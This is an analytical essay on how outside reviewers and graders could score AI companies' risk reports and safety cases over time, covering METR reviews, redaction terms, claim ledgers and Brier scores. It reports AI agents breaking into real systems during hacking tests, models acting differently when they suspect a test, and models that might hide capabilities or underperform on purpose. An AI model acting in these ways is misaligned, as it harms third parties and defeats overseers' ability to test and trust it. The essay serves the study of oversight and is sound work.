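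In May, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but thought Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers changes that Anthropic planned to make, and still reports significant problems with the rigour of the argument. METR (2026) published the update alongside its original review and recommended that people read the original, because the original assessed the report as METR first received it. The original review is also the better choice for grading Anthropic's judgement, because a report improved after a reviewer pointed out its faults is weaker evidence of how well the company assesses risk unaided.

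METR's most important disagreement came in November 2026, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

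METR's repeated agreement with Anthropic's ratings is weaker evidence than it might seem. METR reads Anthropic's conclusion before giving its own, so it may be influenced by it. A word as vague as "low" is also hard to disagree with. If METR believed the risk was 0.2% and Anthropic believed it was 2%, both might accept the same rating.

An estimate that doesn't start from the company's own report would be more informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to this. In a pilot exercise, METR itself assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Assessing the companies at the same time also makes them easier to compare than their own reports do. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* credits Meta with combining its evidence into an overall assessment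 of the risk of losing control of its Muse Spark model, and rates this notably better than what xAI and OpenAI published for Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.5.

### Who can block a review?

The terms of METR's reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

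A veto can distort the public record even if the company rarely uses it. If half of all reviews are harsh and the company blocks half of those, only a third of the published reviews will be harsh, and readers will think better of the company than the reviewers do. Anthropic let METR publish a very critical review in May, and there is no sign that it has blocked any harsh reviews, though readers would have no way to count them if it had.

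The terms have since improved. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but couldn't veto the reports themselves. For the November review, METR had the private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material.

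OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Delays could matter a lot because companies revise their assessments so often. METR's November review came out 113 days after the date it assessed, and Anthropic released a new top model the same month.

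Giving outside reviewers access can also improve the evidence before they write anything. Anthropic found the January hacking incident because it was preparing transcripts for METR.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't asked for an outside review of the August report when Anthropic published it. Anthropic did ask Claude to review the misalignment section, and gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code. The model has an obvious conflict of interest, which it acknowledged, and the review took only 24 minutes. Still, it produced criticisms that Anthropic called fair. It found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. The review also disclosed the internal dispute over the rating. Graders shouldn't treat it as an independent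 check, but outside reviewers can follow up on its specific criticisms.

### How do OpenAI and Google DeepMind rate their models?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly classify what a model can do, while Anthropic's ratings estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create unprecedented ones. "High" models need adequate safeguards before release, and "Critical" ones need them during development too.

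Capability levels are easier to grade, because a tester can measure what a model does with its safeguards off, without waiting for a disaster. The UK AI Security Institute did this kind of check on OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It reported in December 2026 that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and said this supported the rating. The test was somewhat easy, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error had given the models extra access.

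OpenAI has also predicted when its models would reach a given risk level. In June 2025 it said it expected upcoming models to reach "High" in biology. The next month it applied that level to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI decided this outcome itself, and said it was treating the model as "High" as a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A grader could count the forecast as correct if it was about OpenAI's classification, but could not yet grade it if it was about the capability.

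Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its "critical capability levels". In spring 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and that a model might reach the critical level within the next few months. In November 2025 it reported that its new model, Gemini 3 Pro, had also passed the alert threshold but hadn't reached the critical level. That result is consistent with the earlier warning, which said only that reaching the critical level was possible. The company had also sped up its work on safeguards, which was a sensible response to an uncertain warning. If it had given a probability and a date, outsiders could have scored the forecast.

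Both companies' systems have a practical advantage over Anthropic's words because each level has a definition and duties attached. This also gives a company a stronger motive to stay just below a level, or to apply it early to avoid blame.

### Does any rule require companies to grade their past estimates?

Four of the main sets of rules require companies to keep reassessing risk or how they manage it, but none requires companies to score their earlier estimates.

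| Rule | What the company must repeat | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A full risk report | Every three to six months, with extra analyses of some new models |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | The safety report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| | A review of its safety framework | At least once a year |
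| California's SB 53 | A review of its safety framework | At least once a year |
| | A summary for the state of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| New York's RAISE Act | A review of its safety framework | Once a year |

Anthropic's policy comes closest. Each new report must cover changes in safeguards since the previous one, decisions to use new models internally, and any safety goals the company missed. It must also discuss how the changes in safeguards affect the overall level of risk. The gap in the weapons filters falls under that requirement. No similar clause requires Anthropic to reconsider an old rating when it learns something new about a model's behaviour, and the company left the February misalignment rating unchanged.

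The outside checks in the policy have the same limit. A reviewer must address whether a report's information is sufficient, its reasoning sound and its redactions justified, but needn't compare the report with earlier ones. About once a year, another organisation must check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but under the policy this check doesn't cover "substantive outcomes".

Anthropic publicly grades itself on its safety goals. One goal was for its internal testing to be better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. By October 2026, Anthropic (2026) had marked this goal as complete, after its testing matched or beat the best outside submission in all 24 comparisons. The company could report on its old risk ratings in the same way, with a short table giving each rating, the claims it relied on that later proved false, and the rating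 Anthropic would now give for the same date.

Companies that sign the EU Code must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give date ranges or probability distributions, and they must explain their assumptions. A grader could apply the period-by-period log score to a probability distribution published before the model exists, as long as the company kept the definition of the tier fixed and let someone else decide when a model had exceeded it.

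## How can a safety case be held to account between versions?

A company's rating may stay the same while the reasons for it change. A safety case sets out those reasons one by one, so a grader can often check them long before anyone can check the rating.

Koopman (2021), an engineer who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, gives a small example of a safety case. The top claim, the one the company wants people to accept, is that the vehicle avoids pedestrians. Three subclaims support it: the vehicle detects pedestrians, it manoeuvres around the ones it detects, and it stops if it can't manoeuvre. Evidence such as tests and simulations supports the subclaims. The argument also depends on assumptions, such as that someone maintains the brakes.

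A safety case has a stated scope too. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) uses a definition that limits a safety case to a specific application in a specific operating environment, so a case for dry city streets doesn't cover snow. Engineers must also decide what counts as part of the system. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) warns that drawing this boundary too tightly leaves some risks unaddressed, while drawing it too widely makes engineers answer for risks they can't control.

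The top claim can still hold when a subclaim fails if another subclaim does the same job. Suppose the vehicle detects 99.9% of pedestrians, manoeuvres around 99% of those, and stops in time for 95% of the rest. It then avoids 99.85% of pedestrians. If manoeuvring turns out to work only 90% of the time, the vehicle still avoids 99.4%, because it can usually stop instead. But if detection falls to 90%, the vehicle avoids only 90%, because it can't steer around or stop for someone it hasn't detected.

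Even in the milder case, the share of pedestrians it fails to avoid has quadrupled. A company that had claimed only "more than 99%" could still leave its top claim unchanged.

### The eight claims in Anthropic's August case

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report is a larger argument of the same kind. Its top claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm is low, and it splits the total into five terms:

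total risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + routes to harm that Anthropic hasn't listed + deliberately engineered misalignment

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of situations, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss. The first three terms cover unintended misalignment that does harm by one of eight listed routes, such as undermining safety research. Each is a product of the factors in the columns below.

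| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share of harm that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Claim 4 covers this and the next column together | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

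Claim 7 is that the eight routes are sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Claim 1, the premise about covert capabilities, isn't a term in the sum, although several other claims rely on it.

This layout lets critics say exactly where they disagree. Zvi rejects Claim 6 because nobody is likely to have stopped pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much safer than the pervasive kind, since the model could be misaligned when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Someone who accepts both objections can still accept Claims 2 and 3 and work out which terms should rise.

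### How one subclaim lost support

Anthropic supports Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, with four subclaims. These draw on its experience with earlier models (3.1), its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour (3.2), the training its current models received (3.3), and the results of its alignment tests (3.4).

For 3.2, Anthropic had deliberately trained models to be misaligned. The results were too obvious to miss, and Anthropic didn't expect misalignment on that scale to arise without such training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident made Anthropic less confident in 3.2, presumably because OpenAI hadn't set out to train agents that would do this, but Anthropic kept Claim 3 at "very unlikely".

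That can be reasonable, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance of pervasive misalignment, which is odds of 1 to 4. The four subclaims reduce the odds by factors of 5, 3, 2 and 4, or 120 in all, to 1 to 480, which is about 0.2%. If subclaim 3.2 no longer provides any evidence, its factor falls from 3 to 1 and the chance triples to about 0.6%, though both figures might count as "very unlikely". If 3.1 also failed, removing the factor of 5, the chance would rise to about 3%. A company that checks only whether its conclusion "still stands" could lose the evidence for it one subclaim at a time and never report a change.

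Reviewers can record problems with a safety case as they find them. In its updated review of Anthropic's February report, METR graded the main claims separately for rigour, for adequacy of information and for whether it agreed. "Significant issue(s)" meant a problem that cast meaningful doubt on a claim or subclaim without affecting the key conclusion. "Critical issue(s)", a grade METR didn't use, meant a problem severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby, who study safety arguments for software, go further with a method called Assurance 2.0. They write each doubt into the argument as a "defeater" and keep it there after someone has answered it, so that later reviewers can see what the doubt was and how it was resolved.

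In August, Anthropic left one doubt open because it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, which were relevant to Claim 2. It published its assessment of the transcripts on 23 October, alongside an independent report. Readers who had noted the gap could see when the company addressed it.

### Signals that show a claim is false

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that Underwriters Laboratories developed with Koopman. Companies that follow it build a safety case and choose safety performance indicators, which test whether the claims in the case remain true. This gives them a way to find a false claim before it causes an accident.

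*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) describes how an indicator works. The company picks something it can measure, sets a threshold, and assigns the result to one claim in the safety case. Comparing the measurement with the threshold gives "true" or "false", and "false" means the evidence has falsified the claim, even if nobody has been hurt. An indicator may stay "true" for a long time before it changes.

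One indicator from this field is how often a vehicle leaves its safety envelope, the limits within which it should be able to avoid a collision. Suppose a company claims that its vehicle comes too close to a pedestrian at most once every 10,000 miles. Over 100,000 miles, it would expect no more than about ten such events. If it counts 25, the claim is almost certainly false, even if there were no collisions, because a vehicle that met the limit would have 25 or more events in only about one in 20,000 drives of that length.

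The breach means that the company must fix the vehicle or revise the argument. The vehicle may still be acceptably safe, since its brakes may be better than the company assumed. UL 4600 sets no pass or fail criteria, so a company could avoid breaches by choosing a looser threshold.

A hypothetical indicator for AI could track the claim that "our alignment tests are a good guide to real behaviour, because models seldom act differently when they think they are in a test." It measures the share of test transcripts in which awareness of the test shapes a substantive choice, and the claim fails if that share exceeds 40%.

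Anthropic already measures something close to this, although it hasn't adopted any such threshold. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and another model scores the result. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts in which test awareness was connected to a concrete choice:

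| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A threshold of 40% would have failed in November, but Anthropic would have had to choose it in advance, since anyone can pick that number after seeing the table. As cheema points out, the measure also gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A model that behaves slightly better in 43% of tests is less worrying than one that behaves far better in 5% of them. A sounder indicator would compare how often the model misbehaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't.

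### Keeping the argument up to date

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" for frontier AI, borrowing the indicators and computer-checkable arguments from work on autonomous vehicles. Software would help a company write the case, link its claims to current evidence, and find the parts that need revision when the evidence or the model changes. They illustrated the idea with a template for a model's hacking abilities rather than a trial on a model in use.

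AI companies still do most of this by hand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 carried August's "low" rating for misalignment over to a new model. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the next alignment update, in November, as a "delta", a statement of what has changed. A delta is easier to grade than a rewritten report, provided it covers each subclaim as well as the verdict. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

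An update can withdraw an earlier claim and give the evidence against it. On 30 July, Anthropic described three of its hacking incidents as closer to operational failures, and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation after rerunning Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were given the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now attributes the model's behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

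If Anthropic had given its July explanation an 80% chance of being right, a grader who accepted the correction could give that forecast a Brier score of 0.64. She might hesitate, because evidence about what a model "believed" is still weak. A claim about behaviour, such as "the model stops when it sees strong signs that a target is real", would have been much easier to settle.

### A claim ledger

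A company could collect such claims in a ledger, with one row for each subclaim and one column for each version of the safety case. Suppose it publishes versions in January, May and September, and rates the risk "low" each time. In January, it agrees that an outside tester will check three of its four subclaims on 31 December.

| Subclaim | January | May | September | Reason for changes | Result |
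|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Our tests find most faults that outsiders plant in a model | 80% | 80% | 90% | Added new tests in August | True |
| B. The model stops when a target is outside the exercise | 90% | 70% | 30% | Incident at another company in April; poor results in a small trial in August | False |
| C. Our filters are on in every product | 95% | 95% | 95% | None | True |
| D. Safeguards would prevent most of the harm from a rogue model | 90% | 90% | 85% | Less confidence after the August trial | No check available |

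The top claim still gets no score, but the three checked subclaims get Brier scores:

| Subclaim | January | May | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Average | 0.284 | 0.178 | 0.034 |

If each version stood for the same length of time, the time-weighted score is 0.165. In January the company scored worse than someone who answered 50% to everything, almost entirely because of B. By September it had largely corrected the mistake. Readers who saw only the word "low" three times would not have known about the mistake or the correction.

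The fixed date avoids the early-closing problem, which arises because an incident can show on any day that B is false, but only a completed check can show that it's true.

The ledger also has to remain usable when a company rewrites its safety case. Anthropic's February argument about sabotage had four general claims, and the August argument has eight. A company that reorganises its case should state which old rows became which new ones. The grader should keep scoring any row that disappears, so that a company can't avoid a bad score by deleting a subclaim shortly before it fails.

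### Choosing easy subclaims

A company could improve its score by adding subclaims to the ledger that are almost certain to hold. Suppose the company above adds 20 subclaims such as "we have a written security policy", gives each a 99% chance, and all of them hold. Its average for January falls from 0.284 to 0.037, although the company knows nothing more about the risk.

A comparison with an outside reviewer removes this advantage. Say a reviewer gave A, B and C chances of 70%, 60% and 85% in January. Her Brier scores add up to 0.47 and the company's to 0.85, so she leads by 0.38. If both give the 20 easy subclaims 99%, her lead is still 0.38. The grader must compare totals here, because an average would shrink the lead as more easy subclaims were added.

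Vague wording is harder to deal with, because "the model generally stops" is safer for the company than "the model stops in 95 of 100 runs", and both might look respectable in a report. The reviewer could write the checks herself, or choose which subclaims to test after the company has published its probabilities for all of them. The grader can also give more weight to subclaims that matter more to the conclusion, if she sets the weights beforehand. In the earlier four-factor example, losing the first factor would multiply the odds of pervasive misalignment by five, while losing the third would only double them.

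None of this helps with a danger that nobody listed. Zvi makes a similar objection to Claim 7, arguing that Anthropic worked out answers to the eight routes it lists, so its success with them is little evidence about a ninth. Anthropic's February argument also left out the gap in its weapons filters. A company could add a row for this, such as "within a year, a fault that isn't on this list will make us change a rating", and give it a probability. That row would resolve, and a company that kept giving it 2% and finding such faults would soon have a poor record.

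### When subclaims fail together

Multiplying the probabilities in a ledger gives the right probability for the top claim only if the events are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that tests miss a dangerous model and a 5% chance that safeguards fail to contain it. The chance that both fail is 0.25% only if one failure doesn't make the other more or less likely.

They may share a cause. Say there is a 4% chance that the model is good at hiding what it does, in which case the tests and the safeguards each have a 90% chance of failing. Otherwise, each has about a 1.5% chance. Each still fails about 5% of the time overall, but the chance that both fail is now

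0.04 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.015 × 0.015 ≈ 3.3%

which is 13 times the product. Anthropic's argument has this weakness, and the company says so. According to Zvi, the August report concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

Multiplying probabilities can also make an argument look too weak. If a conclusion needs ten subclaims to be true and each has a 95% chance, the product is 60%. But if the subclaims are either all true or all false, the real figure is 95%. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They showed that the methods could produce implausible results, and they wanted more validation before anyone relied on them.

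One reply is to give the shared cause its own row. The company would publish a 96% chance that the model can't hide what it does, and two probabilities for each of the other subclaims, one if that is true and one if it isn't. The calculation above does this, and its answer is correct if the inputs are. Another reply is to publish upper and lower limits instead of multiplying the probabilities. Two safeguards that each fail 5% of the time can't both fail more than 5% of the time, whatever they have in common. The chance that all ten subclaims are true is between 50% and 95%. That range is wide, but it doesn't depend on whether the subclaims are independent.

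A grader can also score the rows without scoring the top claim. Each row's Brier score is valid by itself, even if the rows are related. Shared causes only mean that ten failures may be evidence of one mistake, so she shouldn't count them as ten separate mistakes.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, has a more basic objection to plans that let a company keep going as long as auditors accept its safety case. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors will fall back on unprincipled judgements, and pressure to continue will push them towards approval. A ledger would show some months later which of those judgements were wrong, but it wouldn't make them principled, and the correction may come too late for the model in question.

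The most important row may also be the hardest to check. A test can undermine Claim 1 by showing that a model is good at the skills it would need to hide its abilities. A low score is weaker evidence for the claim, because a model that could hide its abilities might also do badly on purpose. A grader may therefore never be able to mark Claim 1 true, even though she could one day mark it false.
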